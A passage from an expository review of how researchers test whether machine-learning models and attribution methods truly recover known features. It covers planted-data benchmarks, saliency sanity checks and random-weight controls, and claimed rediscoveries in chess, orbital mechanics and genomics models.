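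The neural network had two hidden layers of 16 units and trained until the error on held-out examples stopped falling. The tree model was a random forest, which averages 500 trees grown separately on resampled data. A random forest doesn't follow a gradient, so its results apply to boosted trees only by analogy, though both choose splits one column at a time. The comparison also included LassoNet, a network with a penalty that removes columns, and mutual information, which measures how much information each column alone provides about the label.

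| Ranking method | Ring | XOR | Ring or XOR | Ring, XOR or sum | Causal graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network, input gradient | 31.8 | 57.6 | 34.6 | 53.9 | 14.3 |
| Network, integrated gradients | 30.3 | 56.8 | 34.2 | 53.6 | 14.3 |
| Network, permutation | 30.3 | 57.6 | 33.3 | 52.5 | 11.9 |
| LassoNet | 34.8 | 81.8 | 44.6 | 64.2 | 14.3 |
| Mutual information | 92.6 | 18.2 | 39.6 | 40.8 | 14.3 |
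| Forest, tree gain | 100 | 54.5 | 88.8 | 85.3 | 21.4 |
| Forest, SHAP | 100 | 40.2 | 81.7 | 78.3 | 28.6 |
| Random order | 18 | 18 | 20 | 25 | – |

Each score is the percentage of planted columns ranked in the top $p$. For the first four datasets, it is an average over all table sizes, including tables without decoys, where any ranking scores 100. That is why even a random order scores about 20, a figure that follows from the column counts.

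The network's scores on the ring are low mostly because it failed to learn the pattern. With more than 32 columns, its AUROC was close to 0.5, the value for guessing. The attribution methods also scored nearly the same as each other, as expected if they all described the same badly fitted network. When the researchers trained the network on decoys alone, without early stopping, 64 columns were enough for it to memorise all 1,000 labels. A network of that size has 1,329 parameters, more than one per example. Twelve hours of automated search per dataset for better network settings didn't help much, with AUROCs of only 0.570 on the ring and 0.576 on XOR. *How Good Neural Networks Interpretation Methods Really Are?* (2023 preprint) notes that if a model relies on accidental correlations, any method that describes the model correctly will rank the accidental columns highly.

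The forest did so well on the ring because each ring column is informative on its own, even though its covariance with the label is zero. The planted rule gives these rates:

| Value of one ring column | Share of positive labels |
|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0% |
| 0.20 | 71% |
| 0.50 | 46% |
| 0.80 | 71% |
| 0.98 | 0% |

A single split near the edge therefore separates the classes a little, and the tree can find it by checking columns one at a time. The network adjusts the weights on all columns together, so each of the 2,000 decoys gives it another way to fit noise. On XOR, the share of positive labels is 50% at every value of either column, and the forest lost its advantage, scoring 54.5, slightly below the network's input gradients.

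LassoNet shows that gradient training can find the XOR pair in a large table. It ranked both columns on top in every table of up to 512 columns. Its average of 81.8 is nine elevenths of 100, which suggests that it found neither column in the two largest tables. LassoNet sets its penalty strength by checking predictions on held-out data, and it was the only network tested that didn't fit the labels of a decoys-only table at any size. So the ordinary network probably failed because nothing stopped it from memorising, not because it was trained with gradients.

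The causal graph experiment shows a third reason for a low score. The forest predicted the label fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.754, but SHAP placed on average only two of the seven causes in its top seven. Columns that merely correlated with the label were good enough for prediction, so a ranking could miss the causes even if neither the model nor the attribution method was faulty.

### Gradients that highlight the wrong half of an image

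Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021), in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, planted a feature that networks learn almost perfectly and found that the input gradients still highlighted the wrong places. Each image in their dataset, BlockMNIST, consists of two stacked blocks of 28 × 28 pixels. One block contains a handwritten 0 or 1, which determines the label. The other contains a square patch of lines unrelated to the label. The digit is at the top in a random half of the images and at the bottom in the rest.

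The researchers trained a small fully connected network and ResNet18, a convolutional network. Accuracy on new images was 99.99%, and blanking out the patch changed almost no predictions. The networks clearly relied on the digit, but the gradient maps also highlighted the patch.

The researchers suspected that the gradient for one image also highlights places where other images carry the signal, which they call feature leakage. This differs from data leakage because no information from after the outcome gets into training or evaluation, and the accuracy is real. To test this, they made a second dataset with the digit always at the top and trained new networks on it. The gradients then highlighted the digit but not the patch.

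A smaller version shows how this can happen. Suppose an input has ten positions. One of the first five contains the label, $y=\pm1$, and every other position contains 0. Two functions that predict the label perfectly are

$$f(x)=\sum_{j=1}^{5}x_j,\qquad g(x)=\sum_{j=1}^{5}2\big[\max(0,x_j-0.5)-\max(0,-x_j-0.5)\big]$$

The slope of $f$ is 1 at all five positions, whichever one contains the signal. The slope of $g$ is 2 at the position with the signal and 0 elsewhere. A network with a hidden layer could represent either, but trained networks behaved like $f$. Shah and colleagues also proved a version of this for infinitely wide networks with one hidden layer. If gradient descent converges, it approaches a particular kind of solution, and at least one solution of that kind has equally large slopes at every position that can carry the signal and zero slopes at the positions that never do.

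Adversarial training changes the outcome. It trains a network on inputs shifted slightly in whatever direction hurts the prediction most. Lowering all five positions of an example with $y=1$ by 0.35 reduces the output of $f$ from 1 to −0.75, which is the wrong class, while $g$ still gives 0.3. Training against such shifts therefore favours $g$. The researchers' adversarially trained networks highlighted only the signal in this small problem and in BlockMNIST, although they left open why this works in larger networks.

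The ordinary gradients correctly show that the network relies on the patch's position in general, since drawing a digit there could change the output. They are misleading when someone reads them as the reason for one particular prediction. An overall ranking is less affected, because the five positions that can carry a signal all deserve a high rank and the other five get zero. Feature leakage is therefore a bigger problem for a doctor who wants to know why a model flagged one patient than for a researcher who wants to know which columns matter on average.

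The same researchers looked for the problem in ordinary photographs, where nobody knows the relevant pixels. Their test, DiffROAR, has four steps:

1. Train a network and rank the pixels of every image by the size of the input gradient.
2. Make one copy of the dataset that keeps only the top $k$ per cent of pixels in each image, and another that keeps only the bottom $k$ per cent. All other pixels become zero.
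3. Train a new network of the same design on each copy.
4. Subtract the accuracy on the bottom pixels from the accuracy on the top pixels:

$$\mathrm{DiffROAR}(k)=\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{top }k}-\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{bottom }k}$$

A random ranking scores zero on average. The retraining matters because the original network has never seen images full of blank pixels, and its accuracy could fall for that reason alone.

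The result was positive at every $k$ below 100% for a fully connected network on photographs of house numbers, but on pictures of clothing it was mostly no better than for a random ranking. For larger convolutional networks on two sets of object photographs, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet-10, the result was negative when $k$ was below 40%, so the pixels with the smallest gradients were more useful for prediction than those with the largest. Adversarially trained networks had positive results throughout.

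DiffROAR is weaker evidence than BlockMNIST. It measures what a new network can learn from the pixels that remain, which may differ from what the original network used. Which pixels are removed also depends on the original network's prediction, so the shape of the blank area could reveal the class. But the DiffROAR and BlockMNIST results both indicate that high accuracy doesn't guarantee useful gradients, and that adversarial training improves them.

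### A simulated cell with known gene regulation

The activity of one gene can raise or lower the activity of others. Biologists would like to infer these regulatory links from a model trained on cell data, but they know only some of the true links. Rezaei Jafari, Lazard and colleagues (2026), in *Attribution-Based Diagnostics for Single-Cell Foundation Models*, therefore simulated cells with 128 genes, each directly regulated by ten others chosen at random. They also simulated experiments that raised or lowered the activity of a single gene, with 8,192 cells for each of the 128 genes.

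Their model combined scGPT, a transformer first trained on eight million undisturbed cells, with STATE, a network that predicts how a group of cells responds when a gene is disturbed. They explained its predictions with layer-wise relevance propagation, which works backwards through the layers to divide an output's value among the inputs. For every disturbed gene, this gave a score for each of the other genes. They compared these scores with the true direct effects and with the true total effects. If gene A raises B and B raises C, disturbing A has a direct effect on B, while the total effect also includes C.

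Relevance was examined separately for two inputs. One identifies the gene the experimenter disturbed, and the other contains the activity of all genes before the disturbance. Relevance for the first input matched the true regulation about as well as the model's predicted changes did, and slightly better for total effects. Relevance for the disturbed gene's earlier activity recovered some direct links, but neither their signs nor the total effects.

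The model seems to be the main cause of the shortfall. The changes measured in the simulated cells matched the true links much better than anything derived from the model, so the data contained information that the model had not learned. Averaged over all genes, its predictions had a larger error than a baseline that predicted the same average profile for every disturbance (0.855 against 0.606). The attribution scores also agreed with direct tests on the model. Removing the input that names the disturbed gene nearly eliminated the correct predictions, and the resulting changes correlated at 0.81 with the relevance scores. Hiding a gene's earlier activity gave only weak information about direct links, and so did the relevance scores for that input.

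The study's choice of comparisons is its most useful part for judging rediscoveries. The researchers imagined a biologist who looks only at the six genes that respond most strongly to each disturbance and knows which of them are direct targets. All the scores recovered these targets better than chance when the comparison used randomly chosen targets or the targets of a different disturbance. In most papers, that would look like a successful rediscovery. The researchers then randomly rewired the true network, keeping each gene's number of regulators and targets the same. None of the scores matched the true network significantly better than the rewired ones. The scores had identified genes that respond strongly but did not distinguish direct targets from indirect ones.

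When all links were known, some evidence remained under the stricter comparison. Relevance scores for earlier gene activity matched the direct links in the true network better than those in any of 999 rewired networks. The same scores can therefore pass or fail depending on how many of the true links are known and which properties of the network the random versions preserve.

The study also tested real blood and brain cells, where the models' relevance scores identified known marker genes far better than ranking genes by activity. This is encouraging, but the researchers had chosen the final blood markers partly by checking which candidates differed between cell types in the same dataset, and a model that separates the cell types well is likely to use such genes. The results also depended heavily on the attribution method. In a test that hid inputs in order of their scores, integrated gradients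 did nearly as well as relevance propagation on one of three models, barely better than a random order on another, and clearly worse than random on scGPT.

### Features that a network has learned but hardly uses

Accuracy and attribution describe a model's output, but a network can represent a feature internally without giving it much influence on the output. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) studied networks that relied on a spurious feature, such as the background of a photograph, to classify the object in the foreground. The core feature in such a task is the one that defines the label, such as the shape of a bird.

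The last layer of a classifier computes a weighted sum of internal features, $\sum_k v_k h_k(x)$. Suppose $h_1$ responds to water in the background, $h_2$ responds to the shape of a water bird, and training ends with $3h_1+0.5h_2$. Most training pictures of water birds show them on water, so these weights work well until a water bird appears on land. Researchers kept the earlier layers fixed and fitted new weights $v_k$ on a small set of pictures in which the background did not predict the label. This made the classifier much less dependent on the background, which could only work because the earlier layers already represented the bird's shape.

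An attribution method that ranks the background first for the original network is correct, because the output depends on the background. But the network also learned the core feature without being directed to it. This limits what simplicity bias can explain, because a network whose output relies more on the simple feature may still have learned the complex one.

The new last layer depends more on prompting than the earlier layers do, however, because someone has to know about the shortcut, or at least supply data in which it fails. Later work tried to reduce this requirement. LaBonte, Muthukumar and Kumar (2023) worked on retraining the last layer with fewer labels for such groups of pictures, and *Trained Models Tell Us How to Make Them Robust to Spurious Correlation* (2024) aims to do without group labels by using the trained model itself. The earlier layers may also have learned bird shapes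 before this training, if the network started with weights trained on other photographs. Fitting a new last layer on the starting weights would show how much the later training added.

### Controls with random weights

An attribution map may look plausible without depending on anything the network learned. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) proposed testing for this by comparing a trained network's map with the map from the same network after its weights are randomized. If the map stays the same, it can't describe what the model learned. The test can randomize all the weights at once, work through the network layer by layer, or randomize a single layer. For a linear model $w_1x_1+w_2x_2$, the gradient is $(w_1,w_2)$, so new weights must change the map. A companion test compares the trained network's map with that of a second network trained on shuffled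 labels.

*Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) describes how some popular methods failed, including guided backpropagation, which discards negative values while working backwards through the network. Its maps looked sharp and convincing but hardly depended on the network's weights or the training labels.

The evidence on integrated gradients is mixed. Shah and colleagues list them among the methods that earlier tests found insensitive to random weights. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that every tested method that left the gradients unmodified did respond. The formula may explain part of the disagreement, because it gives a score of zero to any input that equals its baseline. With a black baseline, every black pixel scores zero whatever the weights are, so the outline of a white digit remains visible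 even for a random network.

Failing the test is also inconclusive, because *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) showed that the result depends on the images. It used pictures that contained several objects and trained one model to recognise the shape and another to recognise the digit, so the correct map for each model was known. Plain gradients and guided backpropagation both highlighted the right object and gave a different map for a random network. In a picture with only one object, a correct map and a map that only traces edges can look the same.

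Random weights are an equally important control for sparse autoencoders. Researchers often judge these autoencoders by automated interpretability, in which a language model reads passages that activate a unit, describes what the unit responds to, and then tries to use the description to recognise further cases. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies with random weights. In the largest model, the AUROC curves for the trained and random versions overlapped. A control that gave the network fresh random noise for every word scored close to chance.

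In random networks, though, the units tended to respond to one specific word or a few, while in trained networks the units in later layers responded to a wider range. A random network still passes on information about which word it received, and a unit active only for the word "river" is easy to describe. The score measures how well a description fits, so a unit can score well without reflecting anything learned.

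Random networks don't always do this well. The gap between trained and random networks was larger in the smallest language models, and Heap and colleagues cite work on chess in which autoencoders extracted much more meaningful structure from trained transformers than from random ones, so the control is worth running in each case. Someone who reports that units in a protein model match known binding sites should also count the matches in a copy with random weights, using the same number of units and the same list of sites, because only the trained model's excess matches can count as rediscovery.

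### How far planted data resemble real data

Planted data are easier than real data in some respects and harder in others. The decoys in the ring and XOR tables are independent of everything else, whereas irrelevant columns in a hospital table are often correlated with relevant ones, and some can improve predictions by cancelling out noise in another column. The simulated cells are also easier than real ones because their dynamics are simple and linear. But a pure XOR is harder than most real problems, as Passemiers and colleagues acknowledge.

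The order of the methods can also change. Passemiers and colleagues compared them on 11 existing datasets as well. Since they had no list of relevant features for these, they trained a forest on each method's top features and measured how well it predicted. The forest's own tree gain still came first on average, but SHAP values from the same forest dropped close to the bottom. Multiplying the input by its gradient, which had been mediocre on the planted tables, came third. The exact order means little, because most differences were tiny and methods that took more than three days on a dataset were automatically ranked last there. One of the few large gaps was on MADELON, which the organisers of a feature-selection contest had also constructed artificially. Tree gain scored 0.965 on it and plain input gradients scored 0.613.

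A failure on planted data is therefore more informative than a success. The BlockMNIST experiments prove that gradients can mislead even when a network is almost perfect, and show how. But a method that finds two planted columns in clean, ring-shaped data may still miss a weak risk factor among 80 correlated measurements.

Researchers can narrow this gap by planting a rule in their own table, replacing only the label and keeping the real columns with all their correlations and missing values. In the stroke data, for example, an analyst could generate artificial deaths from a rule that uses glucose and delirium but not age, with about as many deaths as in the real data and effects of a realistic size. The analyst then runs the original training and ranking procedure on many random draws of the label. If age often ranks near the top, its correlation with the other columns is enough to put it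 there. This shows how often the procedure gives a high rank to a feature that played no part in the outcome, but it can't uncover a leak in the original label, which the analyst has replaced.

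## Reported rediscoveries in science and how they were checked

The best-known claims of rediscovery come from chess, astronomy and molecular biology, where researchers can look inside a trained model for the many things specialists already know. Nobody planted the answers, but the researchers' choices may have revealed some of them, and the more those choices revealed, the less impressive the rediscovery is.

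### Human chess concepts in AlphaZero

AlphaZero, a program from DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself, without using human games. Its neural network takes a board position and outputs a probability for each move and an estimate of the game's result. A search procedure uses the network to look ahead and finds better moves than the network would alone. Training then shifts the network's outputs towards those moves and the results of the games.

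McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, tested whether the network had come to represent concepts that human players use. They defined a concept as a function that gives every position a number. Some concepts came from Stockfish 8, a chess program with hand-written rules for judging things like king safety and the mobility of the pieces. The researchers wrote 116 more themselves, including forks, pins and features of the pawn structure. They then took positions from human games, recorded the activity $z(x)$ in one layer of the network, and fitted a linear probe, a weighted sum that predicts the concept:

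$$\hat c(x) = w^\top z(x) + b$$

A layer has 16,384 activity values, so the researchers added a penalty that pushes most of the weights in $w$ to zero. They fitted each probe on up to 100,000 positions, tested it on other positions, and repeated this for every layer at many stages of training.

Early in training, the probe explained very little of the variation in Stockfish's overall score. By step 64,000 of a million, it explained more than 75% of that variation from the tenth layer on. Many other concepts became easier to predict starting around step 32,000, when AlphaZero's choice of opening moves was also changing quickly. A second training run gave similar results.

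The controls make this more convincing. The researchers fitted the same kind of probe to the raw board, and many concepts were harder to predict from the board than from the network's activity. They also trained probes to predict random numbers, to check that a probe could not fit just anything. The early training stages serve as a further control, because the network then has just as many activity values but has learned almost nothing. If the probe could compute the concepts on its own, it should have succeeded at those stages too.

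The probe's largest errors included 12 test positions where it rated White's chances far higher than Stockfish did. In all 12, White could capture Black's queen. Stockfish's evaluation rules don't need to account for a half-finished exchange of queens because its search automatically looks further ahead during exchanges. AlphaZero's network has no such help, so it has to account for the capture itself. McGrath and colleagues say this was the first combination of concept, layer and training stage they looked at, so they did not pick it for its neat result. They also report that probes did badly on several concepts about pawns, perhaps because a probe with few nonzero weights misses information spread over many squares.

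The researchers supplied the rules of chess, a separate 8 × 8 grid for each type of piece, the last eight positions, and convolutional layers that suit a board. None of this identifies good positions. The probes involved much more prompting, since people chose the concepts and provided tens of thousands of correct answers for each. The study therefore shows that AlphaZero contains information about these concepts in a simple form, but not that it uses this information to choose moves. McGrath and colleagues acknowledge that a probe may detect something that merely accompanies a concept. Testing this is hard because changing one concept in a chess position often changes others. For example, moving a pinned queen out of danger also exposes the king to check.

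*Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) searched AlphaZero for concepts that human players lack. The researchers had four top grandmasters study example positions to test whether people can understand and apply such concepts. This approach avoids the problem of choosing concepts from an existing list, but unlike a rediscovery, it has no independent answer to check the results against.

### Orbits with and without Newton's law

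The orbital study by Lemos, Jeffrey and colleagues (2022), in *Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning*, asked for more than a concept that a probe can read out. They wanted the law of gravity as a formula, along with the masses of the bodies. Their data covered the Sun, the planets and the larger moons, 31 bodies in all, at half-hour intervals from 1980 to 2013. The first 30 years were for training. The model computed each body's acceleration as

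$$a_i = \frac{1}{m_i}\sum_{j\neq i} f_\theta(m_i, m_j, r_{ij})$$

where $r_{ij}$ is the displacement between two bodies, $f_\theta$ is a neural network, and the masses $m_i$ are adjustable numbers that training fits along with the network's weights. Only the Sun's mass was fixed, to set the scale.

After training, the researchers used symbolic regression to search more than a hundred million formulas for a short one that reproduced the outputs of $f_\theta$. The formula with the best balance of accuracy and simplicity was Newton's law, $F = -G m_1 m_2\, \vec r / r^3$, which predicted the orbits better than the network did. The masses fitted with the network were off by 9.1% on average over ten seeds, excluding runs that got stuck in poor solutions. When the researchers replaced the network with the formula and fitted the masses again, the error fell to 1.6%.

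The mass estimates were worst for bodies that barely affect any others, such as Mercury and Venus, which have no moons. Newtonian physics predicts this, because a body's own mass cancels out of its acceleration and can be inferred from the data only through its pull on its neighbours. When a model fails where the correct theory predicts it must, that is good evidence of a real rediscovery.

But the researchers had supplied a large part of Newtonian mechanics:

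- The total force on a body divided by its mass gives its acceleration, which is Newton's second law.
- Forces act between pairs of bodies and are equal and opposite, which is the third law.
- The law doesn't depend on location, because the network saw only relative positions, and random rotations of the training data discouraged it from depending on direction.
- The network received the logarithm of the distance, and an exponential function converted its output into a force. On these scales an inverse-square law is a straight line.
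- The formula search received the distance as a ready-made quantity, used only the four basic arithmetic operations, and favoured short formulas.

The data also helped because they followed the law more closely than raw telescope readings would. They came from NASA's Horizons system, which computes positions from a gravitational model fitted to astronomical observations. Training still had to find the masses and how the force depends on mass and distance. Lemos and colleagues acknowledge that the method needs prior knowledge of this kind.

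Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, gave a model much less help. They simulated planets around many different suns and trained a transformer, the architecture behind language models, to predict the planets' next positions. It predicted orbits accurately even for solar systems that weren't in its training data. The researchers then trained it a little further on a small dataset labeled with the gravitational force on each planet. A model that already relied on Newtonian mechanics should need few examples to get the remaining forces right, but this one predicted them poorly. Symbolic regression on its predictions produced a different formula for each slice of the data, and none made physical sense.

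Their general test, the inductive bias probe, is easiest to see in the board game Othello. Different sequences of moves can lead to the same board. The researchers give each board a random label of 0 or 1, train the model further on a few labelled examples, and repeat this with many random labellings. Two quantities summarise the predictions $\hat m(x)$, where $\phi(x)$ is the board that move sequence $x$ leads to:

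$$\text{R-IB}=P\big(\hat m(x)=\hat m(x')\mid \phi(x)=\phi(x')\big),\qquad \text{D-IB}=P\big(\hat m(x)\neq\hat m(x')\mid \phi(x)\neq\phi(x')\big)$$

R-IB is high if the model treats move sequences alike when they lead to the same board, and D-IB is high if it distinguishes different boards. A model that gave the same answer every time would have a perfect R-IB and a D-IB of zero. The Othello models tended to group boards by which moves were legal next, which was all they needed to predict the next move. A linear probe could miss this because, if a network's activity contains several descriptions of the board, probes can find all of them without showing which one the network relies on. The same objection applies to the chess probes.

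In a reply, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced the failure on orbits to specific design choices. Vafa and colleagues had cut each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given every bin its own random starting vector, so the network initially had no information that neighbouring bins are close together. After training, a linear probe could recover the coordinates only roughly ($R^2$ about 0.86), and a circular orbit looked like a fuzzy cloud. A network that can't measure distance can hardly learn an inverse-square law. In a simpler one-dimensional experiment, Liu and colleagues found that the error of this internal map followed

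$$1-R^2 \approx 0.52\, D^{-1.15}\, V^{1.33}$$

for $D$ training points and $V$ bins. Doubling the number of bins therefore takes more than twice as much data to make up for it.

They then used continuous coordinates and added noise to the positions in the training sequences to keep small errors from building up. Given a long history of positions, the transformer fitted an ellipse to the orbit and continued it, as Kepler had done before Newton. When they limited it to the most recent positions, its internal activity came to represent forces. Under Newton's law, the last two positions determine the next one if the time steps are short, while fitting an ellipse requires a longer stretch of orbit.

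The limit on history is a milder assumption than building in Newton's second and third laws, but Liu and colleagues chose it because they knew what form the law takes. Someone studying an unknown system would not know which limit to impose. The study also explains why accurate prediction was weak evidence for Newtonian mechanics, because an ellipse predicts a single planet's path just as well. A training task can favour the expert's description only if competing descriptions do worse at it.

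### Known biology in models of DNA and cells

Evo 2, a DNA model that the Arc Institute published in *Nature* in 2026, learned by predicting the next base in genomes from all domains of life, without labels for genes or proteins. The interpretability company Goodfire worked with the institute to train a sparse autoencoder on the model's internal activity, and reported the results in *Interpreting Evo 2*. Some of the autoencoder's units were active in protein-coding DNA, others at the boundaries between coding and non-coding stretches of a gene, in DNA left behind by viruses, or in genes for the RNA molecules that help build proteins. Some matched α-helices and β-sheets, two common shapes within folded proteins.

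The protein shapes are the most surprising of these. Coding DNA has a pattern that repeats every three bases, which simple statistics can detect, but an α-helix depends on the protein that the DNA encodes, and Evo 2 never received protein structures. To go beyond individual examples, Goodfire compared units with existing annotations using a domain-F1 score, which is high when a unit is active in most of the annotated stretches and rarely outside them.

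Before training Evo 2, the researchers supplied very little beyond DNA and an architecture that can read long sequences. They made more choices after training, when they trained autoencoders on several layers and concentrated on layer 26 because it had the most interesting biological features on a first look. They also used high-quality reference genomes and a list of annotated concepts. A copy of Evo 2 with random weights would be a fair control only if the same search also picked its best layer and best-matching units. Even if a unit in the trained model matched a concept better than any unit in this control, that wouldn't show that the model's predictions depend on the unit.

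Kendiukhov's atlas, *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic* (2026), covers two models of gene activity in single cells. Geneformer was trained on about 30 million cells, and the scGPT version studied on about 33 million. A sparse autoencoder trained on each layer gave 82,525 active units for Geneformer and 24,527 for scGPT. For each unit, Kendiukhov took the 20 genes that activated it most and tested whether five databases linked more of them to a shared pathway, function or regulator than chance would explain. Depending on the layer, between 29% and 59% of units had at least one such match. One Geneformer unit, for example, responded to genes for copying and repairing DNA.

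Some of these units also affect the model's output. Kendiukhov switched off 50 well-annotated units in Geneformer, one at a time. For the median unit, this disturbed predictions for the genes in its annotation 2.36 times as much as predictions for other genes. The same experiment on scGPT gave a ratio of 0.98, meaning about equal disturbance, but it used a placeholder value for every gene's activity, which probably weakened the effect.

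The result for gene regulation was very different. Transcription factors are proteins that control the activity of certain genes, called their targets. Kendiukhov used laboratory data in which biologists had suppressed one gene at a time, including the genes for 48 transcription factors with known targets. Of 100 suppressed genes, 92 changed at least one unit in Geneformer. But the changed units matched the known targets for only 3 of the 48 factors (about 6%), far below the 30% he had set as the criterion for success.

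He then trained the autoencoder on cells from several tissues, in case one cell type had been too narrow. This time 5 of the 48 factors passed, but none of the original three did. If the original matches reflected regulation the model had learned, at least some of them should have passed again.

Kendiukhov concludes that the model itself is the bottleneck. His control weakens one alternative explanation, but others remain. Suppressing a gene changed only about 2.5 units on average, measured in 20 cells, so there was little to match against the targets. He also notes that the database lists only a fraction of the true targets. More support for his conclusion comes from work that Posner and colleagues cite, which doesn't rely on a list of targets. In that work, foundation models of cells did no better than simpler methods at predicting the effects of disturbing a gene.

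A model trained to predict some genes' activity from others predicts better if it learns which genes rise and fall together, as genes in the same pathway often do. It rarely has to learn which gene controls which. One would therefore expect it to learn pathways but not regulation, much as a model can learn that orbits are elliptical without learning the law of gravity.

### An audit of genomics papers

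Well-known cases may be unusually good ones. In *Position*, a paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, Zhou, Huang and Li (2026) examined how genomics researchers usually check what their models have learned. They searched abstracts for terms from genomics, machine learning and interpretability, and found 3,575 papers from 2010 to 2025. They then used a language model, Gemini 3 Flash, to extract from the full texts which interpretation methods each paper used, how the researchers checked the results, how many successful examples they showed, and whether they reported failures.

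Of these papers, 86% used a single interpretation method. Nearly half relied on visual inspection, in which someone judges whether the highlighted features make sense. Most reported one to three successes and typically omitted how many other cases the researchers had examined and whether any had failed. Only 2.81%, about 100 papers, tested an interpretation in the laboratory.

These figures depend on the language model's accuracy. One of the researchers labelled 100 randomly chosen papers by hand and agreed with the language model 98% of the time on average. The two agreed on the number of methods in every paper, so the 86% is probably sound. They disagreed on the type of check in four papers. Only about three papers in such a sample would contain laboratory tests, so the hand check is weak evidence of whether the true share is 1% or 6%. The language model was also told to record zero examples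 for a paper that gives only overall statistics, so a low count of successes isn't always a bad sign. The broad pattern should still hold, but the 2.81% isn't accurate to two decimal places.

A few successful examples are weak evidence that a method works, because even a poor method produces some. Suppose an attribution method finds the right spot in only 10% of sequences. A researcher who looks through 50 sequences has an 89% chance of finding at least three good examples, enough for a typical figure in a paper. Even an honest researcher can easily assume that the clear cases show the method working and the unclear ones are noise.

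Zhou and colleagues then ran their own benchmark on a common task: predicting whether a given transcription factor binds to a stretch of DNA. Each factor tends to bind at a short pattern of bases, called its motif. They fine-tuned three DNA models (DNABERT-2, HyenaDNA and Nucleotide Transformer v3) for five factors. They applied five methods to each model, including integrated gradients and in silico mutagenesis, which changes one base at a time and records how much the prediction changes. For each bound sequence with a known binding site, they took the window with the highest total importance and measured the fraction of it that overlapped the site.

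| Factor | Reason for choosing it | Accuracy | Sequences with an annotated site | Typical overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTCF | Strong motif, should be easy | 95.0% | 41% | Above 0.5 |
| GATA1 | Short, variable motif | 94.1% | 35% | 0.2–0.4 |
| MAX | Strong motif, should be easy | 88.5% | 26% | 0.2–0.4 |
| SP1 | Binds in DNA rich in G and C | 87.2% | 11% | Near 0 |
| TBP | Binds in DNA rich in A and T | 85.3% | 5% | Near 0 |

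The accuracies and overlaps are for Nucleotide Transformer v3, the most accurate of the three models. The share of sequences with a site is the number of annotated sequences divided by the total number of sequences in the dataset, including unbound ones.

The methods also ranked positions differently. Across all positions, the average rank correlation between any two methods was below 0.4. This probably overstates the problem, because most positions in a sequence don't matter and their order is largely noise. For the 20 highest-ranked positions, the most similar pair of methods had a Jaccard similarity of 0.494, which corresponds to about 13 shared positions out of 20. Zhou and colleagues describe this as agreement on fewer than half of the positions, but Jaccard similarity divides the shared positions by all positions on either list. Other pairs had much less overlap.

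### Why the methods missed SP1 and TBP

Zhou and colleagues present the benchmark mainly as a test of interpretation methods, but a near-zero overlap could also come from the model or the annotations. All three probably contributed, in proportions that varied by factor.

For SP1 and TBP, the model is a likely cause of the low overlap with the binding site. The unbound sequences matched the bound ones in length and chromosome, but the researchers don't report matching them for their proportion of G and C. A model can then identify many SP1 regions because they are rich in G and C, without learning the motif. A correct explanation of such a model would spread importance over the whole sequence, so its overlap with a short site would be close to zero. The in silico mutagenesis results also support this explanation. This method changes the input and measures how the model's prediction changes,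 so if it doesn't single out the binding site, the prediction probably doesn't depend much on any single base there.

The annotations may have contributed to this. If half the sequences in the dataset are bound regions, about four in five bound regions have an annotated site for CTCF, compared with one in four for SP1 and one in ten for TBP. A model is less likely to learn binding sites that appear in few of its positive examples. The annotations come from the UniBind database, which locates sites by scanning experimentally bound regions with a computational model of the motif, so some real sites are probably missing. A promoter rich in G and C can also contain several possible SP1 sites, and a method that highlights an unannotated one scores zero.

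The clearest evidence against a method comes from GATA1, where the categorical Jacobian had a median overlap near zero. The other four methods did better on the same model with the same annotations, so the method must account for the gap. This isn't too surprising, because the categorical Jacobian measures how strongly positions in the sequence influence the model's predictions for each other, not which positions indicate binding.

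Zhou and colleagues also tested whether the methods describe the model correctly, by masking positions in each method's order of importance and measuring how far the predicted probability of binding fell. For SP1 and TBP it hardly fell with any method, which they take as a sign that no method reliably found what drives the predictions. But if the probability stays near 1 until almost the whole sequence is masked, no order could have lowered it much, and a random order would probably have scored the same. The model may respond to masked sequences as if they were bound, in which case the test can't tell good methods from bad ones.

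The methods did poorly on MAX, which was supposed to be an easy case. Zhou and colleagues describe its motif as long, but its core, CACGTG, has only six bases, about as many as GATA1's. CTCF may also have had an advantage that the benchmark doesn't measure. The researchers centred each bound sequence on the peak of the binding signal, and binding sites tend to lie near the peak. A rule that always picks the middle of the sequence might therefore overlap many CTCF sites, and the methods should have to beat that rule's score.

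An experiment on the trained model could settle much of this. Someone could insert an SP1 site into unbound sequences equally rich in G and C, insert a scrambled site into copies of the same sequences, and compare the model's predictions. If the real site raises the predicted probability no more than the scrambled one, the model never learned the motif, and no interpretation method could have found it there.

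The paper's practical advice holds whatever the cause. Zhou and colleagues recommend using at least three methods of different kinds, comparing them with random importance scores and with shuffled sequences, and choosing the measure of success before looking at any explanations. Researchers should also report results for all test sequences and say how they selected the examples they show.

### Testing a match against chance

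Many rediscovery claims have the same form: a model ranks a long list of genes, and several of the top ones turn out to be known. Suppose a dataset contains 2,000 genes, 100 of them known to matter for a disease, and 5 of the known genes appear in the model's top 20. A random ranking would put $20\times100/2{,}000=1$ known gene there on average. The probability of five or more is

$$P(X\ge5)=\sum_{k=5}^{20}\frac{\binom{100}{k}\binom{1900}{20-k}}{\binom{2000}{20}}\approx0.0024$$

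The numerator counts the ways to draw $k$ known genes and $20-k$ others, and the denominator counts all possible sets of 20. A common approximation, which treats each place in the top 20 as a separate 5% chance, gives 0.0026. Either way, fewer than 3 in 1,000 random rankings would do this well. Kendiukhov's annotations are based on the same calculation, known as Fisher's exact test, with a correction for the number of tests.

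The calculation assumes that every set of 20 genes is equally likely to rank highest. Real rankings violate this assumption in several ways, which greatly changes the probability.

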